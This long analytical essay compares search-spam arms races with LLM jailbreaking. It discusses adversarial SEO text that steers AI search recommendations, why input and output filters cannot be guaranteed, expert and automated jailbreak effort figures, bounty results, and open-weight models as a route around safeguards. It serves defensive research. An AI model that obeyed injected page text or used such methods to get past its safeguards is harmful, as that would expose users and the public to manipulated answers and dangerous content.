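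Suppose a good position in search results is worth $10 to a site, and each point of a quality score costs $2 to fake. Faking is then profitable only for a site that needs fewer than five extra points, so a search engine that wants sites with true scores above 20 should set the bar at 25. A site with a true score of 19 would have to spend $12, so it stays out. A site with a true score of 21 gets in, but it has to spend $8 on faking points, which it wouldn't need to do if nobody cheated. If the price of a point fell to $1, the bar would have to rise to 30, and sites with true scores just above 20 would have to fake even more points.

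Hardt and colleagues proved that a defender can get as close as it likes to the best possible result with a single threshold of this sort if costs are separable. Costs are separable when each version of a text or page can be assigned a number, and the cost of changing one version into another is the new version's number minus the old one's, or zero if the new number is lower. For general costs, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs look unrealistic, because changing between any two versions must cost nothing in at least one direction. Paraphrasing a sentence, for example, would usually take about as much effort as paraphrasing it back.

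The approach did well in an experiment even with wrong assumptions about how hard each change is for spammers. Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a link or phone number was hard for spammers, who need customers to reach them, and that changing the number of words was easy. Their classifier beat a standard one even with only a small amount of cheating. The researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, so the result depends on spammers behaving roughly as the model predicts.

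Search engines and AI developers don't publish their classifiers, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy isn't a robust solution, because outsiders can learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who have to estimate the rule from examples of those decisions, much as a jailbreaker does from each refusal.

The defender may also have to learn about attackers. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the defender doesn't know how hard it is for people to change what they submit, and has to work it out from their responses over many rounds. If the same mix of people keeps arriving, a defender that learns well enough ends up at the stable point of the one-round game. A tool that makes rewriting easier, as language models did for content spinning, would change the mix, and the defender would have to start learning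 again.

### The prisoner's dilemma in AI search

Spammers also compete with one another. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) studied AI search engines, which read several web pages and recommend a product. They made pages for invented cameras and added text to some of them to influence the AI model. This text raised Bing's rate of recommending an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands.

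They then had four pages compete and varied how many attacked. When all four did, every product was recommended less often than when none did. Nestaas and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which, whatever the others do, each player does better by attacking, but all end up worse off than if nobody had attacked.

The charted results fit this description only partly. They appear to show how much each additional page gained or lost by attacking too. On Bing, the first attacker's own rate didn't change, the second's rose 32 percentage points and the third's rose 28, but the fourth's fell 16. On Perplexity, running Claude 3 Opus, the fourth's fell 99 points, because the model often refused to recommend anything when several pages contained attacks. If this reading is right, the owner of the last honest page had good reason not to attack. A search engine may be able to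 discourage attacks by recommending nothing when nearly every page attacks, though its users would get no answer.

The experiment was also somewhat artificial because the researchers used their own little-known website and asked the search engines to look at it. Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem.

### When restraint holds, and when a partial defence backfires

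Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, examines what happens when the same rivals meet repeatedly. Two sites share a market worth 1 in each round. An attack costs c and works with probability p. If only one site's attack works, that site takes the whole market. If both work, the sites split a market that has shrunk to a fraction β of its value, because users get worse answers. With p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and β = 0.4, a site's average profit per round is:

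| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Site holds back | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Site attacks | 0.65 | 0.325 |

In a single round, each site does better by attacking, so both attack and earn 0.325 instead of 0.50. In repeated play, a site that attacks may provoke its rival into attacking in every later round. Restraint then holds if

δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²),

where δ is what a dollar of profit in the next round is worth today. With these numbers the limit is 0.3/0.65, or about 46 cents. It rises to 60 cents if the rival retaliates only once for each attack. If the 0.1 is a single payment for software that a site can reuse, the limit is 67 cents under permanent retaliation, because carrying on the attack costs nothing more.

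Hu shows that when sites differ, the outcome depends mainly on the one with the most to gain from attacking, such as the one with the cheapest attacks or the least patience. Most established businesses value next month's profit at well over 67 cents on the dollar, which favors restraint, but a spammer who expects to vanish from the results within days has little reason to care about later rounds. The model also assumes that each site can see whether its rival attacked, which is doubtful when the attack is text hidden from readers.

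Making attacks less effective can also backfire. Suppose an attack costs a tenth of its success rate, so that weaker attacks are cheaper, and a dollar next round is worth 55 cents today. If attacks always work, mutual attacks leave each site with only 0.1 a round, and that prospect deters both from attacking. If the search engine halves the success rate, mutual attacks leave each site with 0.375, which is no longer bad enough to deter them, so both attack.

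Some partial defences have no effect. If the sites in this example could choose how strong an attack to build, the most profitable one would work about 38% of the time, so lowering the maximum success rate from 100% to 50% would change nothing. Hu recommends penalising attempts whether or not they succeed, because this also lowers the profit from weak attacks.

Jailbreakers don't divide a market, so neither the dilemma nor Hu's condition applies to them directly. The advice about penalising attempts still applies, because it works for the same reason as the $12 ban.

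### Limits on judging meaning

All these games assume that the defender can recognise harmful text, given enough resources. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that some harmful text will always escape detection, for three reasons.

One reason applies to requests and replies that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore allow every harmless program and block every harmful one. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. It also rules out only a filter that is right about every program. A filter can avoid letting harmful programs through by blocking any program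 it can't work out, but it will then block more harmless ones.

Another result shows that a filter that checks only the model's reply has to allow everything or block everything if it must treat disguised harmful text as harmful. The result assumes that the model can apply any reversible disguise the user asks for, that the user can undo it, and that the filter doesn't know which disguise the user chose. Any innocent-looking reply might then be a harmful one in disguise.

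The proof covers every possibility, however unlikely. A soup recipe could be a coded answer to a forbidden question, but a filter that let soup recipes through would almost never be wrong. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the request along with the reply, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Models in 2023 often made mistakes following complicated instructions, though tools that run code could help them. In Anthropic's later tests, disguised answers were still much less accurate than plain ones, so an average attacker may get past the filter but not get a useful answer.

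The third problem arises when a user asks for harmless-looking parts of a task in separate conversations and combines them. If the filter judges each conversation alone and each part should be allowed, understanding the text better won't help. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so the method helps experts more than beginners. In the extreme case, where the parts are single letters, the user would need to know the whole answer in advance. Glukhov and colleagues recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. A developer that reviews an account's whole history might notice the pattern.

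### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Developers want input classifiers that use much less compute than the main model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that such filters can't protect every model. For any sufficiently varied supply of harmless prompts, there is some model, and some supply of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two supplies apart. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the condition as a filter "substantially cheaper than the model it guards".

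The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography that some puzzles are quick to create but take a fixed amount of time to solve, however many computers work on them. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. The model can run a computation that the filter can't, which is an extreme form of the gap between a browser and a crawler.

So no general recipe for low-compute input filters is safe for every possible model. The proof doesn't show that the filter on any particular commercial model will fail, or that an ordinary user could find prompts that defeat it. Ball and colleagues designed a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real losses before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million. They also have results for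 much stronger filters, but these require the model to share a secret with the attacker or to have a key built in for the purpose, so they matter mainly if someone has tampered with the model.

Checking the output as well doesn't remove the problem in theory. Ball and colleagues proved that for any model there is another model, and a definition of harm, for which no practical output filter can separate harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter uses more computing than the model, but in their proof neither can check directly whether an output is harmful. Their example is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for making a known weapon are closer to that case.

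The paper concludes that safety can't come from filters outside the model. In practice that is too strong, because outside filters have already made jailbreaks much harder to find. The proof is still a reason to prefer detectors that use the model's own computation, such as Anthropic's probe, because it doesn't cover them. The probe may still be unreliable, and only testing can show how often it fails.

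None of these proofs shows how often attacks succeed or how much they cost. They rule out a guarantee against every attack on every model, but they allow working attacks on a particular model to become so rare or expensive that hardly anyone tries. In the two-style game, when rewriting cost $12, the attacker could still have got past the filter but had no reason to.

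## Measured levels of spam and of jailbreak effort over time

Game models and proofs leave convergence, escalation and stabilisation all possible. Attackers and defenders are still fighting, but that doesn't show which is happening, because they could be partway through any of the three. Finding out which is closest requires counting successful attacks in the same way for years. A few researchers have done this for parts of search. The record for jailbreaks is shorter and mostly measures how long experts need to find an attack.

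### Hacked sites in drug searches, 2010 to 2013

The longest search study is *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* by Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014). From April 2010 to September 2013, they ran Google searches from a list of 218 drug-related queries and collected over 5 million results to find hacked sites that redirected visitors to illicit shops, mostly unlicensed pharmacies.

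Redirecting sites made up about 30% of the results in late 2010 and nearly 60% in late 2012, then fell by roughly 20 percentage points in 2013. Licensed pharmacies made up 0.2% of the results over the period. Only 26 of the 218 searches suggested an illegal purchase, and redirecting sites were also the most common result for searches about things like side effects, so the results didn't simply reflect what searchers wanted.

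The researchers compared the share of redirecting results before and after several changes by Google and browser makers:

| Change | What happened to redirecting results |
|---|---|
| February 2011: Google's Panda update | Fell 2.3 points within a month, then rose 15.5 points between April and June |
| October 2011 to March 2012: Google gradually stops passing search terms to sites | Rose 9.9 points |
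| July 2012 to January 2013: Firefox, Safari and Chrome adopt encrypted search | Stopped growing, then fell |

Hiding the search terms should have hurt the many hacked sites that checked them. But Google had announced its change well in advance to help honest site owners, and the notice also gave spammers time to prepare. Leontiadis and colleagues think the browser changes may explain the later fall, though they couldn't show this.

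Some of the fall in redirects came from spammers changing method. In 2013, direct links to unlicensed pharmacies became more common whenever redirects became rarer, so illicit results as a whole fell by less than redirects did. Spammers might also have switched to redirects that the researchers' crawler couldn't recognise, so the researchers submitted 213,705 saved page samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Redirects that the crawler missed made up at most 7% of all results in 2013, too few to cancel out the fall.

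The exposure window shortened over the same years. Half of the hacked sites found in 2010 had stopped redirecting or left the results within about 30 days, and by 2013 this took about 15 days. Yet the number of hacked sites per 100 results rose from about one to nearly four. A spammer whose sites last half as long needs twice as many to keep the same number working, and these spammers evidently found more than that. They may also have chosen targets that were slower to react. University sites had been the slowest to clean up in 2010, and when they improved, .org sites began to lag behind.

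Defenders put less pressure on the traffic brokers, the intermediate sites that passed visitors from hacked sites to shops. On an average day the researchers found about 900 redirecting results but only 41 brokers. Among sites seen for more than one day, half of the brokers lasted at least 86 days, while half of the hacked sites lasted at least 34 days.

Until late 2012, spammers used more hacked sites as defenders removed them faster, which looks like escalation. But nobody measured what a hacked site cost. If the price fell by three-quarters, spammers could have used four times as many without spending more. Some of the later growth may also reflect better detection, because the researchers' crawler began to recognise redirects that relied on cookies in April 2012. The 15.5-point rise in 2011 came before that change and is more reliable. The data ended less than a year into the 2013 decline,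 which is too short a period to show convergence.

### Product reviews, 2022 to 2023

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tested the common complaint that search is getting worse by tracking the results of 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this in August 2022 and then roughly every two weeks from late October 2022 to September 2023.

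Their main measure was affiliate links, which pay a site's owner a commission when a reader clicks or buys something. An honest review can contain them too, but the pages with more than 100 were all spam. The researchers also labelled the most common sites by hand, but the two labellers agreed on only 76% of them. They often disagreed about whether a site was a magazine or a "review farm" that produces shallow reviews in bulk.

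Bevendorff and colleagues set out in advance what each outcome would look like. Spam would rise over the long term if search engines were losing, fall if they were winning, and leave the results and come back if the two sides kept adjusting to each other. They judged the last outcome most likely. On the most link-heavy pages in Google's results, the number of affiliate links dropped around Google's updates in September 2022 and in February and April 2023, and crept back up in between. Spam sites usually disappeared quickly, while review farms often dropped out for a while and returned.

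The researchers attribute the largest effect to two updates in August and September 2022. Their data can't confirm this, because they collected nothing between 24 August and 26 October. Google lists four updates in that gap, including a core update and a spam update that the researchers don't mention when explaining the effect.

Google's results ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than they started with. In Bing's results, the number of links on the most link-heavy pages fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from a higher level than Google's. The vocabulary of pages on all the search engines became steadily more repetitive, which can be a sign of mass-produced text. Search engines may have reduced affiliate spam while mass-produced pages spread.

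The level moved up and down within limits, which is closer to stabilisation than anything in the drug study. But a year is short enough that the swings could hide a slow trend. The researchers also didn't measure what either side spent, so the same curve could come from both sides working harder and harder without either gaining an advantage.

The level of affiliate marketing was high in any case. Pages with affiliate links made up 29% of Google's results and 42% of Bing's, but only 2.35% of a large collection of popular web pages. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because most web pages have nothing to do with shopping. A fairer comparison is with the 18% found in results for the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple research search engine that ranks pages by matching words. ChatNoir's ranking is much cruder than Google's, but few marketers have reason to design pages for it.

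### Google's reports on its own results

Google has data on every search and published yearly spam figures for 2019 to 2022. The table combines figures from Google (2020), Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Webspam Report 2020*, Google (2022) and Google (2023).

| Year | Spam that Google found | Share free of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 25 billion pages a day | Over 99% of visits |
| 2020 | 40 billion pages a day | Over 99% of visits |
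| 2021 | Nearly six times as many sites as in 2020 | Over 99% of searches |
| 2022 | Five times as many sites as in 2021 | Over 99% of visits |

"Over 99%" is too coarse to show whether spam has stabilised at this very low level. The spam share could have risen ninefold, from 0.1% to 0.9%, without changing the reported figure. At a billion visits a day, that would be a rise from one million spam visits to nine million. The reports also don't explain how Google estimates the share, which presumably leaves out spam that Google never recognises.

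The amounts found are even harder to interpret. Together, the last two rows mean that Google found almost 30 times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2020, which could reflect more spam, better detection or both. For example, Google reported a 70% reduction in hacked spam in 2021, and a year later reported that it had become ten times better at detecting hacked sites. The older system may have missed many hacked sites, so the real reduction in 2021 is uncertain.

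Google reports lasting success against particular methods. It cut spam that users posted on other people's sites by 80% in 2018, and such spam didn't grow in 2019. But over the same few years, Google saw more sites filled with copied or automatically generated text. It then reduced their effect on searchers by more than 60% in a year.

For later years there is only the public list of spam updates. The list kept by Search Engine Roundtable (2025) begins in June 2021. Google announced four updates in the rest of that year, two in 2022, one in 2023, three in 2024 and one in 2025. In 2026 Google listed three by the end of August, and a fourth followed in September, as Southern reported. These counts show no clear trend, and they don't measure how much spam was left.

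Some people in the industry think spam is growing. Near the end of 2025 Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search marketing at the Telegraph, argued in Search Engine Journal's *Why Google's Spam Problem Is Getting Worse* that Google was losing to AI-written pages and expired domains. He based this partly on the total time Google's ranking updates took, which fell from almost 130 days in 2024 to about 70 in 2025. Duration is a poor measure of Google's effort, since its March 2026 spam update rolled out in under a day. He also cites a journalist's count of more than 8,300 French news sites written by AI, but the count doesn't measure how many visitors Google sent them. His point about expired domains is more informative. Spammers were already buying them in 2005, so at least one method has survived twenty years of countermeasures.

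### Why the search figures don't form one curve

It is tempting to put the measurements in order and draw a line through them:

| Period | Google searches | What the researchers or Google counted | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to August 2011 | Drugs, top 100 results | Cloaked pages | 9.4% |
| Late 2012 | Drugs, up to the top 32 | Hacked sites that redirect | Nearly 60% |
| 2016 study | Luxury brands | Cloaked pages | 11.7% |
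| 2022 | All visits from search | Whatever Google classes as spam | Under 1% |
| 2022 to 2023 | Product reviews, top 20 | Pages with affiliate links | 29% |

A line through the table's figures would be meaningless, though it would show spam rising sixfold, almost disappearing and then returning. In 2011 two groups were tracking drug searches on Google. The cloaking crawl by Wang and colleagues gave the 9.4% in the table, while Leontiadis and colleagues had already found around 30% in late 2010 and saw a sharp rise the next summer. They used different search terms, looked at different numbers of results and counted different things. If those choices can more than triple the figure within a year, a similar change between two studies from different years isn't evidence of a trend.

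The low overall spam rate and the very high rates for some searches can also both be right. If one visit in 1,000 came from a drug search and 60% of those visits led to spam, they would add only 0.06 percentage points to Google's overall rate. A search engine can therefore do badly for years in the areas where spam pays best while more than 99% of all visits from it are free of spam.

Each series can still be compared with itself. Neither of the two long outside studies shows spam falling towards zero and staying there.

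### Old and new manipulation of AI search

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether traditional search spam works on AI search engines in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. They made 11,800 Google searches and selected 1,000 cases in which a spam site appeared in the top 50 results. There were 200 cases each of cloaking, redirection, keyword stuffing, link farms and "semantic confusion", which mixes illicit advertising into copied legitimate text. They then ran the same searches three times on each of nine AI search products.

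An AI search engine can stop a spam site at three stages. It may decide not to search, it may search without retrieving the site, or it may retrieve the site and leave it out of the answer's sources. On average these stages stopped 15.7%, 98.2% and 85.2% of the attempts that reached them. The share that got through all three was

0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148 ≈ 0.0022,

so the products stopped about 99.78%, and roughly one attempt in 450 succeeded.

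Much of this may have little to do with recognising spam. The test used only cases that had already succeeded on Google, so any search engine with a different index or ranking would probably leave out many of the same sites. AI search engines also tend to reword a user's query before searching. When Chen and colleagues sent reworded queries back to Google, 98.16% no longer brought up the spam site. This was because the spammers had targeted the original wording, not because Google had become better at detecting spam.

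ChatGPT let nothing through, but it didn't search for 75.8% of the queries. In more than two-thirds of those cases, this was because it didn't treat the words as a search request, not because it refused for safety reasons. Testing a second ordinary search engine, such as Bing, would have shown how much of the 99.78% is specific to AI search.

The researchers then designed seven methods for AI search. They built 450 test sites advertising invented brands, with 50 sites for each method, 50 plain sites and 50 using semantic confusion. They asked the products for recommendations from these sites only and counted how often each group appeared. The two most effective methods were filling pages with the reworded queries that an AI search engine was likely to use and breaking the text into shorter passages. On most of the seven products that would open the pages, pages using either method had at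 least twice the plain pages' share of appearances. On Perplexity, for example, plain pages made up 7% of the test pages retrieved, while pages using the two methods made up 20% and 28%.

Semantic confusion was the most successful traditional method in the first test, but in the second it never did better than a plain page. This old form of rewriting had stopped working on these products, and new forms replaced it as soon as someone designed them.

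The two results can't be combined into one success rate, because the 99.78% comes from spam competing with the whole web, while the doubling comes from a closed contest in which some test site was likely to appear regardless. If the nine groups had been equally good, each would have had 11% of the appearances. The experiment shows which methods work best on the products, but a spammer on the open web would also have to outrank established sites. Some people are evidently trying, since *GEOHunter* (2026) maps a network outside the laboratory that tailors pages to AI search, a practice called "generative engine optimization".

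### Expert time to find a universal jailbreak

The record of jailbreaks from the first year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 consists largely of collections such as JailbreakChat, which show that attacks worked but not how much effort each took. The best-known measurements of effort come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released in December 2025. The institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023, often with the developers' cooperation.

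Testers measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They used requests about biological misuse to compare two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The earlier system took 10 minutes to break with a publicly known method, while the later one required a new attack and took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

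Some of the 40-fold gap may be a difference between companies rather than progress over time. The UK government called it an improvement "between model generations", but the trends report doesn't name the two systems or say that one company made both. The report also found that recent models from different developers took very different amounts of expert time to jailbreak.

The testers eventually found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Whether the defence succeeded depends on the attacker's time limit. An expert limited to one hour per system would have broken the earlier system but not the later one, so the attack success rate would have fallen from 100% to zero. With ten hours, it would have stayed at 100%. The measurements show that attacks are taking longer, which is one part of convergence, but not that success is falling towards zero for attackers who have time to continue.

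Newer results for hacking requests show no further rise in jailbreak effort. In spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including tasks with many steps. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the testers from checking the final version.

The next model, GPT-5.6, went through several rounds of testing before its release. According to the security firm Penligent, OpenAI's documentation says that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Escalation and stabilisation both involve this cycle of attacks and fixes. The cycle would lead to convergence only if each round took clearly longer than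 the one before, but the jailbreaks found within hours took no longer than it took to break the better biology safeguards in 2025.

The 2025 and 2026 figures cover different subjects, so comparing them directly would repeat the mistake of joining up the search studies. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute (2025) reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Given that range, six hours for cyber requests could be a large improvement over earlier cyber safeguards, but there is no earlier cyber figure to compare it with.

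Expert time may also become a less useful measure of a defence's strength. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that took months to develop but cost only a few hundred dollars to run. Once such a program exists, the hours an expert needs to repeat the attack could fall sharply even if the defence hasn't changed.

### Developers and subjects that lag behind

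More capable models haven't automatically been harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The testers concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences, so a rising trend can stop or reverse if companies lose interest.

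In mid-2026, the cost of jailbreaking a model still varied widely between companies. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break in FAR.AI's tests, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An average across these four models would not represent any of them, and it would change whenever a company joined or left the test, even if every model stayed the same.

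The result for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't necessarily conflict with the jailbreaks that government experts found within hours. Before release, OpenAI had blocked the specific attacks the experts reported, and FAR.AI didn't use attacks that adjust to a model's responses. The tests show that a model can resist a large collection of known techniques and still be jailbroken by people who study it.

Freely downloadable models have improved least. Davies reports that they were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Users can remove the refusal training and switch off separate classifiers. The developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so exposure can't be limited to a short period, and an attack that works on a copy will keep working on it.

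Jailbreak effort differs by subject partly because some kinds of misuse, such as weapons requests, have few harmless counterparts. Developers have also added monitoring for particular subjects and rely on refusal training alone for others. The strong results for biology are therefore weak evidence about fraud or harassment.

### Bounty results at Anthropic

Anthropic's reward programmes provide the longest series of results from one developer on roughly one subject. Nobody fully broke the 2025 prototype, but it refused too many harmless requests to be usable. One team found a universal jailbreak in the public contest that HackerOne described.

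In Cunningham and colleagues' later tests, finding one took an average of 27 hours against the old pair of classifiers and 100 hours against the exchange classifier. Nobody found one for the final system in 1,736 hours.

Robustness in the bounty results was high at the start, fell when Anthropic made the system practical, and then recovered. The recovery matters more than the fall because refusals of real requests stayed low, at 0.05% for the final system, and the system needed less compute. In the early stages of convergence, attacks should take more effort without false positives rising, and these results fit that pattern more closely than any other series in search or jailbreaking.

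The bounty results cover one company's defences against requests about weapons, and the participants, questions and rewards changed between rounds. They also reflect only the people the bounty attracted. If the best attackers lost interest as the task got harder, the number of jailbreaks found would fall even without better defences.

### Fixed disguises and attacks that adapt

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, June 2026) tested the two models on a much wider range of harm than weapons. A program tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other models then judged each apparent success, and a majority had to agree that the answer was harmful.

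Disguises that alter a request's appearance in a set way had almost stopped working. Most of the remaining successes came from programs that rewrote a request after each failure. These programs involved no human expert and usually needed only one or two rewrites. The judges confirmed 1,620 harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and 702 from Fable 5. That is at most 21% and 9% of the requests, and less if several attacks succeeded on the same request.

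In both jailbreaking and search spam, defences worked against one method, and attackers who still wanted the result switched to another. Testing only the fixed disguises would therefore have wrongly suggested that jailbreaking these models was nearly over. Counting only redirects in 2013 would have been similarly misleading about search spam, because direct links to the same kind of pharmacy became more common as redirects declined.

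Franco concludes that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". The numbers support that for the full range of harmful requests. They are also consistent with the bounty results, because a harmful answer to one request is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak for weapons questions. They don't show whether the overall level is rising or falling, since the study tested both models at one time. Fable 5 gave fewer than half as many harmful answers as the older Opus 4.8, which is encouraging, but two models are too few to show where the level will settle. Running the same 7,826 requests against each new release, with attack programs updated to match, would produce a series for jailbreaks like the one the drug searches produced for spam.

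## Differences between the two contests that change the forecast

Neither of the long search studies shows spam disappearing, but jailbreaks could turn out differently. Six differences between the two contests seem large enough to change the forecast, though not all in the same direction.

| Difference | Effect on the forecast for jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Spam pays only in bulk, while one answer from a model may do grave harm | Developers can't let attack success settle at a spam-like level on the gravest subjects |
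| Spam has to be public, while a jailbreak can stay private | Longer exposure windows and less reliable measurements |
| A search engine has to judge quality, while a developer can name forbidden outputs | Convergence more likely on narrow subjects |
| A developer can check each reply and retrain the model under attack | Convergence more likely |
| Attackers can switch to a model that anyone can download | Fewer attacks on guarded models, but not necessarily less harm |
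| Language models produce variants cheaply for both sides | Either way, depending on how far the defence relies on wording |

### Severity against volume

Spammers need many successes. In its review of 2012, the security company Kaspersky estimated that a million spam emails cost about $150 to send and that each resulting click cost at least $4.45, which implies at most 34 clicks per million emails. A click on a Facebook advertisement cost about ten cents. With so few clicks, even a modest improvement in filtering hurts spammers a lot. If a filter that missed 2% of spam improved to miss only 0.1%, one-twentieth as many messages would arrive, and each click would cost about $89.

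Cutting the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 2% to 0.1% would barely hinder someone who wants a single answer from a chat model. Suppose each attempt costs ten cents and attempts succeed independently. The average cost of an answer would rise from $5, for 50 attempts, to $100, for 1,000. Such an increase would ruin a spammer, but a determined jailbreaker could easily afford it.

Much depends on how many answers the harm requires. Anthropic believes a weapon builder needs dozens. At the lower rate of one success per 1,000 attempts, getting 50 answers would take 50,000 attempts, and a developer that monitors accounts should notice long before the builder has them all. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle because it keeps working until the developer blocks it.

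Severity also changes how much a defender should be willing to spend. If one in a million successful jailbreaks led to a disaster costing $10 billion, each success would cost $10,000 on average. No search engine would spend that much to remove one more spam page. An AI developer might therefore keep paying to stop rare attacks on weapons topics long after a search engine would have accepted the spam that remained. For jailbreaks that produce insults or bad poetry, the developer has no more reason to continue than a search engine does.

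### Attacks that nobody else sees

A spam page earns nothing from search until a search engine lists it, so spammers have to put their pages where defenders can find them. The network of hacked sites that Wang and colleagues infiltrated also had to link its pages to one another to raise their rank, and other researchers have used the history of such links to identify whole campaigns. Owners of hacked sites posted the network's strange code online to ask what it was, and Wang's team found earlier versions by searching for phrases from it.

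A jailbreak may leave no trace outside the developer's own records. It has no site owner to complain and no public links to connect one attack with the next. The developer therefore has to rely more on each account's history, but an attacker can spread attempts across several accounts.

Piet and colleagues report the best results for retraining, but those results cover only jailbreaks that people could reuse and share. Single-use jailbreaks take more effort, which probably deters most people. The attackers who aren't deterred are likely to have the most to gain, so a detector's record against shared jailbreaks may overstate how well it would do against those attackers.

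Keeping a jailbreak secret is expensive, though. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that cost $10,000 to find, the cost works out to $10 each. Someone who tells nobody bears the full $10,000 and, once the jailbreak is blocked, has to find another without help from anyone else's discoveries.

### What a developer controls and a search engine doesn't

It is easier to agree on whether a reply contains the steps for making a particular weapon than on whether a web page is good enough to deserve its rank. People often disagree about web pages, as the two people who labelled review sites for Bevendorff and colleagues did. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, language models wrote a list of criteria for each forbidden question and then checked how many a reply met. Spammers would soon learn to satisfy any such list for "a useful review of headphones".

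This advantage covers only some subjects. A working exploit is also easy to recognise, but whether a model should provide it depends on who is asking. For fraud and harassment, the forbidden text can be an ordinary polite email. On these subjects the developer has little advantage over the search engine.

A developer can also retrain the model under attack and monitor its activations, whereas Google has no such control over the people spam is ultimately aimed at. In Anthropic's final system, a probe on the main model's activations sends some exchanges to a separate classifier, and the decision on those exchanges gives the probe's score 55% of the weight and the classifier's 45%. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest feeding the classifier's signals into the main model's choice of words, so that the model would steer away from a harmful reply as it wrote.

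It is less clear how much retraining the main model adds. Two of the systems compared guarded different Claude models, but this was thought to have little effect on the comparison, because earlier work had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers. Retraining the main model probably matters most for subjects that have no classifier.

### Open-weight models as an alternative for attackers

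If one model refuses a request, an attacker can try an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Such models are widely used; OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had over 3 million downloads a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

An attacker who switches to an open-weight model mostly gives up a few months of progress. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. Its estimate for general ability was about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026, so it isn't obvious that the gap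 is still closing.

A model that is six months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI's researchers gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. In biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. It scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and the best models scored within five points of the estimated level of human experts. The closed model's refusals therefore denied an attacker very little of whatever that test measures.

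According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the largest open-weight models take a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, so for now the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That may not last, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match the frontier within a year. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is still at least weak evidence that few people capable of it want to attempt it.

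The availability of open-weight models makes success rates on guarded models harder to interpret. If the most determined attackers switch to open-weight models, attacks on guarded models could become rarer and less successful, and the figures would look like convergence even though those attackers were still active. Open-weight models could also make attacks on guarded models more successful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to look for weaknesses in similar closed models without the closed models' developers noticing.

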